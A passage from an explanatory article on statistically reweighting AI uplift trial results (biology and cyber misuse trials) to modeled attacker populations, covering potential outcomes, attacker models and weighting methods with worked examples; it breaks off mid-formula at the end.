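# Reweighting AI uplift trial results to a modeled population of attackers

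## What do AI uplift trials measure, and in whom?

An AI uplift trial is an experiment that measures uplift, which is how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task compared with how the same people would perform without it. The organizers recruit volunteers, randomly assign them to work with or without the AI, and compare the two groups' results. Researchers run such trials to study productivity and education. AI developers and governments also run them to judge whether a model would help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, and so whether it needs stronger safeguards.

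The volunteers in these misuse trials are mostly students and professionals with no wish to attack anyone, but the trials inform decisions about people who would. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect, has methods for using an experiment's result in the people who took part (the trial sample) to estimate what it would have been in a different group (the target population). One method is giving more weight to participants who resemble that group. Nobody appears to have published an uplift trial reweighted to a population of attackers, so doing this means combining the literatures on uplift trials and causal inference.

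### Two outcomes for each person

If a volunteer attempts a laboratory task with access to an AI model and fails, whether the access made any difference depends on how the same person would have done in the same weeks without it. Causal inference therefore defines two potential outcomes for each person, Y(1) with AI access and Y(0) without it. The person's uplift is Y(1) − Y(0). A trial reveals only one of these outcomes for each participant, so it cannot measure individual uplift.

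The average is another matter. If chance decides who gets access, the people in the AI arm are a random draw from the whole trial sample, and their mean result estimates what the entire sample would have scored with AI. The control arm's mean estimates what the entire sample would have scored without it. Subtracting the control mean from the AI mean gives an estimate of the average effect:

average effect in the sample = average of Y(1) − Y(0) over everyone in the trial

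On a task that people either complete or fail, AI access changes nothing for participants who would succeed either way or fail either way. Others would succeed only with AI, and a few perhaps only without it, because its output would mislead them. The average effect of AI access is the share who would succeed only with AI minus the share who would succeed only without it. An average near zero can therefore mean that AI does very little, or that it helps some people and hinders about as many.

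Without random assignment, the comparison would be hard to interpret, because people who choose to use AI may be more able or more motivated than people who don't. Random assignment is unrelated to these traits, including any that nobody thought to measure, so the arms differ only by chance, and chance matters less as the arms get larger. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes this logic for one of its own productivity trials. It forms two comparable groups from the same population, gives one of them the AI, and attributes any later difference in outcomes to the AI. In such trials, the population is whoever the organizers managed to recruit.

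Uplift also depends on what the control arm can use, which is usually the ordinary internet. Some recent studies compare two AI models instead. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which people wrote plans for a biological task using either the developer's own model, Beam, or an existing model, Kimi K3. The Beam group scored lower. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, participants worked on a programming problem with either an older or a newer model. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. These designs estimate the difference between two models' uplifts, which helps a developer judge whether a release adds to what people can already get. They don't measure how much either model improves on having no AI.

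### What three trials found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported what was then the largest and longest randomized trial of AI help with hands-on biology. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices each worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks involved no dangerous pathogen. The trial randomly assigned 77 novices to an AI arm, which had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to a control arm, which had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

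The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the AI arm (5.2%) and five in the control arm (6.6%) completed them, a difference of −1.4 percentage points. With only nine successes in total, the estimate is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates (AI to control) runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI steeply reducing the success rate or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, but the tasks were much harder than expected. Partial results look better for AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI arm succeeded against 55.3% of the control arm, just short of statistical significance, and the AI arm was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the team monitored. A model that pools the tasks also suggests a modest benefit.

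Twenty-five participants left early or missed too many sessions. The main analysis counts them as failures in their assigned arm, which preserves the randomized comparison. Among the 128 who attended nearly every session, the gap in cell culture was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. But attendance came after assignment, so the people who persisted with AI may differ from those who persisted without it.

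The trial estimates the effect of having access to the models, however much participants use them. Some participants in the AI arm hardly used the models, and 40% never uploaded an image for a model to analyze. In an account METR published, one of the trial's authors points out that such a result depends on both what the model can do and how well participants use it, and that it may understate the effect outside the trial if users are slow to learn. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and their colleagues reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and found that the mid-2025 models also made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. They expect that trials with newer models could find more uplift.

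AI access made a much larger difference on computer-based problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices problems from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) rather than the accuracy rates. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, making it roughly three and a half times as high.

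This study randomly assigned 47 of its 57 participants to a condition, typically for a single coding task. These 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience. The other ten, whose fields included English, film and psychology, alternated between AI and no AI from one problem to the next in a fixed pattern. Alternation compares each person with themselves, which removes the effect of differences in ability between people, but nobody answers the same question fresh in both conditions. Six of the eight test sets rely on these ten people. Their several hundred answers can provide a good deal of information about the questions but little about how uplift varies between different kinds of people.

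*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the two biology results and suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. This is plausible, but the studies also differed in their participants, time limits and scoring, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of task type.

The main evidence on cyber attacks comes from a trial that UK AISI commissioned from the research institute RAND, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted a set of security challenges, half of them with AI models and half without. The participants fell into skill tiers, so the team could estimate uplift separately for novices and technical participants. On the easiest of three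 attack chains (sequences of steps that make up a complete operation), AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI, and most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but chance could account for both differences.

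Model refusals kept participants from getting some of the help that the AI could have given. Half of those with access had a model refuse a request at least once, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-ups. In the laboratory trial, by contrast, Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. "AI access" therefore meant something different in each trial, regardless of who was using it.

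Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, later repeated the RAND challenges with AI agents, which carry out a series of actions on a computer by themselves. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour with little guidance, whereas the human participants had up to eight hours. Reweighting the RAND participants would estimate what 2025 chatbots did for a different set of people, but it would not account for the abilities of these newer agents.

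### Who takes part

Randomization determines which volunteers get the AI, but not who volunteers. Participants in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had to be adults with good enough English to follow written protocols, be free for four hours every weekday for eight weeks, agree to random assignment, and have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. The researchers recruited in the Boston area through advertisements at universities, social media, recruitment platforms and community events, and paid participants by the hour with a bonus for finishing. Of those who took part, 81% were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The arms were well balanced, so the comparison is fair for these 153 people, but neither arm included anyone with a year of laboratory experience.

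This kind of recruitment is normal. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025 about uplift studies they had run or were running. Most teams used convenience sampling, recruiting whoever they could reach through partner organizations, social media and targeted outreach. The interviews covered 16 studies, of which 15 were randomized and seven dealt in some way with worst-case misuse. Sample sizes ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

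The practitioners described recruitment as a central limit on external validity, the extent to which an effect found in one study holds for other people and settings. Security researchers can't recruit malicious actors, so they use proxies such as students, professionals or domain experts. Paskov and colleagues report that these proxies differ systematically from real adversaries in their motivations, incentives and constraints. Even lawful specialists can be too expensive, and one interviewee who wanted to study AI in legal work recruited law students instead of practicing lawyers for that reason. Familiarity with AI also varies. Another interviewee expected that a complete beginner would get little uplift at first but might do well after six months of practice.

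Only sixteen people were interviewed, most of them based in the United States and only one employed by an AI company, so the interviews probably reflect academic and independent trials better than those developers run in-house. The point about attackers, though, hardly depends on who was interviewed.

Of the differences that Paskov and colleagues list, training and skill are easier to measure than motive. A questionnaire can record training, and a short test can measure skill, before the trial begins. But a paid student may be content to stop when the session ends, while someone intent on an attack might persist for months, or might lack a proper laboratory and work in fear of discovery. An analyst has to decide who counts as an attacker before making any such comparison.

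### When the average is wrong for somebody else

A difference between volunteers and attackers matters for the average effect only if uplift varies with it. A covariate is a characteristic measured before the trial begins, such as laboratory experience, though Hong and colleagues collected their baseline surveys in the fifth session, some days after work had started. An effect modifier is a characteristic on which the size of the uplift depends. Many covariates predict success without modifying the effect. In a hypothetical trial where experienced people succeeded 20 percentage points more often than beginners in both arms, experience would strongly predict success, but uplift would be the same for both groups.

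Whether skill changes the effect of AI access can depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose AI access multiplied everyone's odds of success by 4.16, the figure from Zhang and colleagues. Someone with a 5% chance of success would rise to about 18%, a gain of 13 percentage points, and someone with a hypothetical 40% chance would rise to about 73%, a gain of 33. Skill changes the gain in percentage points here, even though the odds ratio is the same for everyone. Percentage points are usually more useful for questions of risk because they translate directly into additional successes per hundred attempts.

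Skill may modify uplift in either direction. Novices may gain more because AI supplies what they lack and experts already have. Aguirre and colleagues read their 18 and 5 points as a possible sign of this levelling. People with training may instead gain more because they can ask better questions and notice wrong answers, as Hong and colleagues argue when discussing why their novices gained so little. In line with this, IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports large gains for experienced teams that used AI agents, and weaker results for less skilled ones, in a hacking competition run by the security company Hack The Box. But the competition was not a trial, and the 120 teams with agents may already have differed from the 958 without them.

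How uplift varies with skill also depends on the task's difficulty. If a task is too hard for everyone, with or without AI, uplift is zero at every skill level, which is close to what happened on RAND's harder chains. If experts can complete the task without AI, only less skilled people can gain from using it. And if an AI agent can do nearly the whole job alone, almost everyone who can operate it succeeds, so uplift is roughly 100% minus a person's chance of success without AI, and is largest for the least skilled. Whether uplift rises or falls with skill may therefore change from task to task and from one generation of models to the next. The trials so far are too small to settle this. Hong and colleagues' subgroup tests found no clear effect modifier, but they could cover only one task.

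A small calculation shows what is at stake. Take RAND's two estimates at face value, 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants, and suppose that a trial sample consists of equal numbers of each. The equal split is invented, as are the other shares below. The average effect in the sample is

0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 5 = 11.5 percentage points

Now let the target population be 10% novices and 90% technical people, with the same uplift in each group as in the trial. Its average effect is

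0.1 × 18 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.3 percentage points

The trial's figure is nearly twice too high for this population. For a population with 90% novices the average would be 16.7 points, and the same figure would be too low. With two skill groups the size of the error follows a simple rule:

sample average − target average = (novice share in the sample − novice share in the target) × (novice uplift − technical uplift)

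In the first case, the error is 0.4 × 13, or 5.2 points. The error is zero if the volunteers have the same mix of skills as the attackers, or if both skill groups gain equally from AI. A larger trial changes neither factor, so adding a thousand volunteers in the same proportions would make the 11.5 estimate more precise but no more accurate for the attackers.

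## Which attackers should the result describe?

Before anyone can carry a trial's result over to attackers, they have to say what the attackers are like. An attacker model is an assumed distribution of attackers' characteristics, such as skill, training and resources. In its simplest form, the analyst divides people into cells, each made up of people who share the same values of the chosen covariates, and gives every cell a share of the attacker population. The quantity to estimate is then

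average effect over the attacker model = sum over all cells of (the cell's share of attackers × the average uplift among attackers in that cell)

The 6.3 points above, for a population of 10% novices and 90% technical people, came from this formula with two cells. The result describes performance on the trial's task with the trial's kind of AI access. It is not the probability of an attack, which also depends on how many people try.

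### Four meanings of "attackers"

The "population of attackers" can mean the people who want to cause harm, the people who would act on that wish, the attempts they make, or the attempts weighted by the harm each would do if it succeeded. These can have very different mixes of skill.

Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out some cyber attack, of whom 900 are novices and 100 have technical training. In a given year, 5% of the novices make one attempt each, and 20% of the trained people make three each. A successful attack by a trained person does five times as much harm as one by a novice. These numbers are all invented, but the last column of the table again uses RAND's estimates of 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants.

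| Population | Novices | Trained people | Novice share | Average uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with intent | 900 | 100 | 90% | 16.7 |
| People who attempt an attack | 45 | 20 | 69% | 14.0 |
| Attempts | 45 | 60 | 43% | 10.6 |
| Attempts weighted by harm | 45 | 300 | 13% | 6.7 |

The same trial result gives an average of 16.7 or 6.7 points, depending on what "attackers" means. To predict the number of additional successful attacks, an analyst needs the mix of attempts. With 105 attempts a year and an average increase of 10.6 points, there would be about 11 more successes a year. To predict additional harm, the analyst must also include harm in the weights. Trained people then account for about two thirds of the increase, even though AI access helps them much less.

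The harm weight should be the harm an attack would do if it succeeded. Weighting by attackers' past harm would count success twice, because past harm already depends on who succeeded. Counting attempts also assumes that AI access helps as much with a person's third attempt as with the first, which trials seldom test.

In cybercrime, a few people can account for most of the activity. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) summarizes a workshop where experts discussed a model of ransomware attacks. It reports an observation from the workshop that the top eight initial access brokers, criminals who sell entry to networks, are responsible for 80% of all listings. An attacker model that counted every broker equally could therefore mostly describe people who do little of the business. The ransomware model estimates the number of actors separately from the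 number of attempts each makes in a year, so the population of attackers can be distinguished from the population of attacks.

### Where an attacker model comes from

Past cases are an obvious starting point, but there are few of them. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the nonprofit GovAI, used a database with 48 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024. Even after a request for more data, the education of about half of them remained unknown. A distribution of attackers' training based on these cases would therefore rest on about two dozen people.

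The cases that reach a database are also a biased selection. They overrepresent careless people, who get arrested, and capable people, whose attacks cause visible harm. Plots that the police foil quietly, or that the plotters abandon, may leave no public record. The abandoned plots matter particularly for uplift, because AI might have helped someone who gave up when the work proved too hard. The gap between recorded cases and people with intent may be large. Righetti counts about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years, while some of the experts interviewed believed that more than ten people a year have the intention.

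Threat intelligence, the information that companies and governments collect about active attackers, is more current but has similar problems. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, warn of selection effects when observing behavior that people try to keep secret, and point out that attackers' skills, resources and intentions are hard to determine. AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* adds that reports of AI-enabled fraud don't always specify which model the criminals used. In AISI's tests, the few responses that looked ready to use came almost entirely from open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. People can run such models on their own computers, so an AI company that studied misuse through its own logs would miss those users.

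AISI tested each fraud scenario with three attacker profiles: non-technical individuals, technically skilled individuals and organized groups. Profiles like these can serve as the cells of an attacker model, but the model also needs an estimate of how common each type is.

Analysts ask experts to estimate what the records don't cover. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a general procedure that includes estimating the risk when attackers use little or no AI, asking experts how AI would change each factor, and using simulation to carry their uncertainty through to the final figure. The procedure makes the experts' judgments explicit, but it can't correct them if the experts know the same few public cases or misread the question. Attacks are also too rare for forecasters to learn much from their mistakes.

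The largest survey behind the GovAI model shows how wide the disagreement can be. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. They asked what proportion of various groups would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to create an epidemic weapon. By Righetti's account, the central answers were about one in 100,000 for people with relevant expertise and one in 10 million for others, but the range for the others was one in 100,000 to one in 100 million. Righetti found some answers implausibly high, suspected that participants had misunderstood the question, and gave the survey less weight than comparisons with other kinds of violence.

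Population counts have the best data but the weakest connection to attackers. Governments record how many people earn a degree in microbiology each year, but not how many of them intend harm. A degree is also a rough measure of skill, since some graduates have forgotten what they learned and some people without degrees have taught themselves. Counts are most useful for setting the size of each group, which the analyst then multiplies by a much less certain rate of intent.

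### The GovAI model

Righetti combines all these kinds of evidence, except secret intelligence, to model one narrow threat, in which one to five people engineer a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The model multiplies six factors: the number of people with the relevant education and enough money, the share who could do the laboratory work, the share of those who could also overcome practical obstacles such as detection, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the deaths that would follow.

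The first four factors differ between three groups. To estimate the number of biologists, for example, Righetti starts with about 2,600 relevant American doctorates a year. He multiplies this by 16 graduating classes, rather than all 45 of working age, because earlier classes were smaller and their skills may be out of date. He then keeps the 60% who could afford the equipment and multiplies by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world. This gives roughly 100,000 people, which he raises to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates.

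The table shows the central values. Where there are two, the second is for a scenario in which a trial finds that AI access adds 10 percentage points to the share of STEM graduates (people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics) who can do the laboratory work, and in which AI also helps with planning.

| | Wet-lab biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
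| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Of those, could overcome practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Righetti's summary tables label the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but the parameter section and the arithmetic use it as a success rate. In the second row, only the 10-point change for STEM graduates would come from a trial. The doubling for PhDs and the tenfold increase for others are Righetti's judgments about people the trial would not include. Reweighting a trial could replace such judgments with measured effects, but only for the kinds of people who took part.

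Righetti applies the attempt rates in this table to people who are already able to carry out the attack. Multiplying all four rows therefore gives the expected number of capable attackers only, meaning people who would try and have the ability to succeed in making and releasing a virus. Without AI, about 74% of them are PhDs, 20% STEM graduates and 7% others (the shares are rounded).

These shares would be the wrong weights for an uplift trial because they describe people who would succeed without AI. On a task that people either complete or fail, those people have no uplift to gain. AI could make someone successful only if they would try but fail without it. The attacker model therefore has to cover everyone who would make an attempt, capable or not.

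Righetti doesn't directly estimate the population of everyone who would try. If the same attempt rates held for everyone in each group, that population would be about 2% PhDs, 23% STEM graduates and 76% others, almost the reverse of the mix among capable attackers. Righetti assumes gains in laboratory success of 20 points for PhDs, 10 for STEM graduates and 0.9 for others. The average gain is 3.3 points when weighted by the shares of everyone who would try, but 16.8 points when weighted by the shares of capable attackers.

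However, applying the rates to everyone is a strong assumption. It implies about 18 serious attempts by STEM graduates over 30 years, whereas Righetti's reading of past cases suggests about two, plus an unknown number that went unrecorded. Several of the experts Righetti interviewed also pointed out that people who expect to succeed may be more willing to try. In that case, the rate among people without the ability would be lower than in the table, and trained people would make up more than 2% of the true mix. But Righetti derived the rates partly by dividing past cases by whole populations, regardless of ability, so it is unclear from the model which people the rates describe.

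Attackers can also be divided by persistence, not just education. Righetti estimates that of those who put in at least a month of effort, about 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. The survey by Williams and colleagues suggests that persistence matters a great deal, as the median participant gave a STEM graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months and 7% after a year. An attacker model based on degrees alone would put someone who quits after five weeks in the same cell as someone who keeps going for a year.

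Eleven reviewers (six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters) made their own estimates with the model in March and April 2025. The median expert estimated that 75,000 people could carry out such an attack without AI and 350,000 could with it, while Righetti estimated 89,000 and 981,000. The median expert expected the annual chance of an epidemic to rise from 0.2% to 0.6%, and Righetti expected it to rise from 0.15% to 1.05%. The reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's figures, which may have pulled their estimates toward those figures. The participants in the earlier survey had not read the draft. Their answers implied a rise from about 0.3% to 2%, but the question they answered may also have covered laboratory accidents.

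Reviewers disagreed about the mix of attackers, even where they agreed on the total. Some thought technical graduates were less likely than other people to become violent extremists, while two argued the opposite. One reviewer rejected the idea that PhDs are 30 times as likely as people without STEM degrees to intend an attack. If all three groups had the same attempt rate, the PhD share of capable attackers without AI would fall from 74% to 16%. An analyst who uses this model should therefore try several mixes.

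### When AI changes who attacks

In an uplift trial, the organizers ask every participant to attempt the task. Outside the trial, access to AI may also affect who tries. Righetti reasons that more people would try if they knew AI made success much more likely, so the AI scenario doubles the attempt rate for STEM graduates and others but leaves the PhD rate unchanged. Combined with the changes in ability, the higher attempt rates shift the mix of capable attackers from 74% PhDs, 20% STEM graduates and 7% others to 21% PhDs, 61% STEM graduates and 18% others.

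With the attempt rates held constant, the expected number of capable attackers rises a little more than fourfold. If the two rates double, it rises sevenfold. Even a perfectly reweighted trial could help estimate only the fourfold increase, because the rest comes from more people deciding to try.

The evidence for this doubling is thin. One reviewer considered raising the attempt rates but decided this was too speculative, and two others raised similar doubts. Righetti also notes that COVID-19, which showed the world what an epidemic can do, doesn't seem to have made biological weapons more salient to ISIS or al-Qaeda. The ransomware experts described in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* also disagreed about new entrants. Some pointed out that criminals need an established name to make credible threats, and AI doesn't supply one. The experts also discussed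 how existing groups might automate more of their work or turn to smaller businesses, which would change the mix of attempts without adding attackers.

If AI does draw people in, their contribution is different from that of existing attackers. Someone who would have attacked anyway adds their uplift, Y(1) − Y(0). Someone who would not have tried without AI had no chance of success before, so their whole success rate with AI is new. Assuming that AI access deters nobody,

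additional successes = (existing attackers × their average uplift) + (newcomers × their average success rate with AI)

In an invented case, AI raises the success rate of 100 existing attackers from 10% to 20% and attracts 50 newcomers who succeed 12% of the time. The existing attackers add 10 successes and the newcomers add 6. If the newcomers would have succeeded 4% of the time without AI had they tried, their uplift is 8 points, and using that uplift instead of their success rate would count 4 added successes rather than 6.

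The right population therefore depends on the decision. A developer who wants to know whether a new model makes existing attackers more capable should use the people who would attack without that model. Most of them can already use older models, so the control arm should have those too. To estimate the total effect of a release, the developer needs both terms of the formula, with a separate attacker model for the newcomers. An agency planning defenses for when the model is already available needs the success rate, rather than the uplift, of the population that attacks with AI. Anyone deciding whether to restrict a model already in use should start with the same population. Some of its members would keep attacking without the model and lose only their uplift, while others would stop.

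### Novices or experts?

Much of the public debate about AI and biological weapons concerns novices, as did the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Critics of this focus argue that experts matter more. The suspected author of the 2001 anthrax letters was a professional anthrax researcher, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, was an organization rather than a lone amateur. *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, by almauroni, quotes a related criticism from Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson. They write that the field concentrates too much on the "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglects states and terrorist groups.

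If trained people make better use of a model, they may benefit from it well before beginners do. Policymakers who wait for a trial to show uplift in novices could then act too late. By the GovAI figures, if AI doubled the laboratory success of PhDs and helped nobody else, the expected number of capable attackers would rise by about three quarters, but a trial of novices would show no effect.

The GovAI model has more than 100 STEM graduates for every wet-lab biology PhD, so a small gain among the graduates can produce more successful attackers than a larger gain among the PhDs. Experts who can already succeed also have less to gain from AI. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because it is technically hard, and that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. On this view, past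 attackers are a poor guide to future ones, because they don't include the people who were stopped by the technical difficulty.

Whether numbers outweigh skill depends on how many difficult steps an attack has. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models an attack as a chain of independent steps, with many weak actors and a few powerful ones. It finds that the most likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, but that weak actors can quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls. In an invented example, an expert has an 80% chance of completing each step and a novice has a 40% chance, so the expert's advantage doubles with every step. If there are 1,000 novices for each expert, the two groups would produce about the same number of successes in a ten-step attack, where the expert's advantage is about 1,000 to 1. In a five-step attack the advantage is only 32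 to 1, and novices would produce about 31 times as many successes as experts. AI that takes over some of the steps would therefore shift the danger toward novices. Montague (2023) reads the paper as placing most of the danger with the numerous weak actors, and notes its caveat that a single much harder step might invalidate the conclusion.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. In the GovAI figures, PhDs make up about three quarters of capable attackers without AI, but they account for only about 12% of the increase when AI becomes available. STEM graduates account for 68% and others for 20%. It is therefore reasonable to concentrate on experts when assessing the present threat, and on people with less training when assessing what a highly capable model would add.

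That calculation counts every attack equally, and Righetti assumes the same chance of an epidemic and the same number of deaths for all three groups. Several reviewers disagreed, and one expected molecular biologists to be able to cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as STEM graduates. If a PhD's attack did only a little over seven times as much harm as anyone else's, that would be enough for PhDs to account for half of the increase in expected harm.

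## How does reweighting work?

Reweighting combines a trial's results with a model of the attacker population. It estimates what the trial's average result would have been if each type of participant had been as common in the trial as in that population.

### Generalizing and transporting

Statisticians distinguish between generalizing a trial result to a target population and transporting it to one. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) uses "generalizing" when the people studied come from inside the target population, and "transporting" when at least some of them come from outside it. A hospital network that tests a treatment on some of its own patients to estimate the average effect in all of them is generalizing. If a health ministry in another country uses the same trial to estimate the effect in its own patients, it is transporting. *Extending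 inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018), a tutorial for medical researchers, instead uses "transporting" whenever the target population includes people who would not have been eligible for the trial.

Applying an uplift trial's results to attackers is transporting by either definition. As far as anyone knows, the volunteers are not attackers, so they don't belong to the target population. Many attackers would also have been ineligible for the trial, for example because they have more laboratory experience than Hong and colleagues allowed.

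The formula for the weights depends on whether the analyst generalizes the trial result to a population that includes the volunteers or transports it to one that doesn't. A transported result depends on exchangeability, the assumption that volunteers and attackers with the same covariates have the same average uplift.

### Averaging the cells

The simplest method, post-stratification, takes the formula for the average effect over an attacker model and fills in each cell's uplift from the trial:

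estimated uplift among attackers = sum over cells of q(x) × (success rate with AI in cell x − success rate without AI in cell x)

Here x is a cell and q(x) is the share of modeled attackers in that cell. Because access to the AI was assigned at random, the comparison within each cell is as fair as the comparison across the whole trial, though it includes fewer people.

With RAND's estimates of 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants, and an invented attacker model of 80% novices, post-stratification gives

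0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × 5 = 15.4 percentage points

An even mix gave 11.5. The example only illustrates the arithmetic and ignores the sampling error in the estimates by Aguirre and colleagues.

Post-stratification needs an estimate for every cell, and each added yes-or-no characteristic doubles the number of cells. Four such characteristics make 16 cells, or 32 groups once each cell is split between the two arms. If the 157 RAND participants were spread evenly over those groups, each group would have about five people.

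### From cells to weights

An analyst can get the same answer by giving each participant a weight. Let p(x) be a cell's share of the trial sample. The trial's own average effect is the sum of p(x) × uplift(x) over all cells. The attackers' average is

sum of q(x) × uplift(x) = sum of p(x) × [q(x) / p(x)] × uplift(x)

Multiplying and dividing by p(x) leaves the value unchanged and makes the right-hand side the trial's average, with each participant given a weight of q(x)/p(x). If novices make up half the trial and 80% of attackers, each novice gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each technical participant gets a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

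The next table shows an invented trial of 400 people whose uplifts match RAND's 18 and 5 points.

| | Participants in each arm | Successes with AI | Successes without AI | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 100 | 28 | 10 | 1.6 |
| Technical participants | 100 | 65 | 60 | 0.4 |

Without weights, 93 of 200 people succeed with AI (46.5%) and 70 of 200 without it (35%), a difference of 11.5 points. With weights, the success rate in the AI arm is

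(1.6 × 28 + 0.4 × 65) / (1.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 100) = 70.8 / 200 = 35.4%

The same calculation gives 20% for the control arm. The difference is 15.4 points, as in post-stratification.

The two methods agree exactly here because each arm has the same mix of skills. Suppose chance had put 110 novices and 90 technical people in the AI arm, and the reverse in the control arm, with the same success rates in each cell. Weights of 1.6 and 0.4 would then make novices 83% of the weighted AI arm but only 77% of the weighted control arm. The estimate would fall from 15.4 to 12.6 points because the AI arm would have a larger share of novices, who succeed least often. The analyst can prevent this by computing p(x) separately in each arm, which restores the estimate to 15.4 points. The organizers can also prevent it in advance by randomizing novices and technical people separately.

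### Inverse odds of participation

Cells are impractical when there are many covariates, or when a covariate such as years of experience can take many values. The usual solution in medicine is to combine the trial participants with a sample from the target population in one dataset and model the probability that a person with characteristics x belongs to the trial. Logistic regression is a common choice. Each participant's weight is then the inverse of their odds of being in the trial:

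weight = probability of being in the target sample given x / probability of being in the trial given x

By Bayes' rule, the inverse odds equal the earlier ratio, q(x)/p(x), multiplied by a constant, the size of the target sample divided by the size of the trial. Suppose an analyst adds 1,000 simulated attackers, 800 of them novices, to the invented trial of 400. The inverse odds are 4 for novices, with 800 attackers and 200 participants, and 1 for technical people, with 200 of each. These weights are 2.5 times the q(x)/p(x) values of 1.6 and 0.4, and the constant 2.5 cancels when the analyst divides by the sum of the weights.

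*A Critical Review of Methods for Real-World Applications* (Ling, Montez-Rath and colleagues, 2022) gives this formula alongside the one for generalizing, which uses the inverse of the probability instead of the odds. In the example, inverse probabilities would give novices a weight of 1,000/200 = 5 and technical people a weight of 400/200 = 2. Novices would then make up 71% of the weighted sample, which is their share of the attackers and volunteers combined. The estimated average for that combined population would be 14.3 points.

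Dividing by the sum of the weights also keeps the estimates within the range of possible outcomes. Dahabreh and colleagues warn that without this step, a few large weights can push an estimate outside that range, for example to a success rate above 100%.

Reweighting has changed the results of real trials. *Extending Inferences from Randomized Controlled Trials to Target Populations* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 15 medical papers that extended a trial's result to ordinary patients. In one trial, 8,864 patients received either 12 or 30 months of anti-clotting treatment after a heart stent. The longer treatment reduced clots in the stent by 1.01 percentage points and increased serious bleeding by 0.89 points. After researchers weighted the participants to resemble 568,540 patients in a national registry, who were older and had more illnesses, the benefit shrank to 0.40 points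 and the harm grew to 1.15. Both new estimates were compatible with no effect.

Ling and colleagues discuss ten addiction treatment trials that Susukida and colleagues reweighted to match patients in national treatment records on nine characteristics. After reweighting, the effect was no longer statistically significant in three trials and became significant in two others. Some of these changes may be noise, because the trial participants differed greatly from the national patients, which makes reweighted estimates unstable.

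### When only averages are assumed

Attacker models are often too vague to give a share for every cell. An analyst may assume that 80% of attackers are novices and that attackers average two years of programming experience, without specifying how common each combination of skill level and experience is. The ratio q(x)/p(x) is then unknown.

The analyst can instead choose weights that make the trial's weighted averages equal the assumed ones. Many sets of weights would usually do this. Entropy balancing picks the set that is closest to equal weights, using a measure of distance from information theory. Sheng, Sun and Huang (2026), in *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift*, give the solution, which has the form

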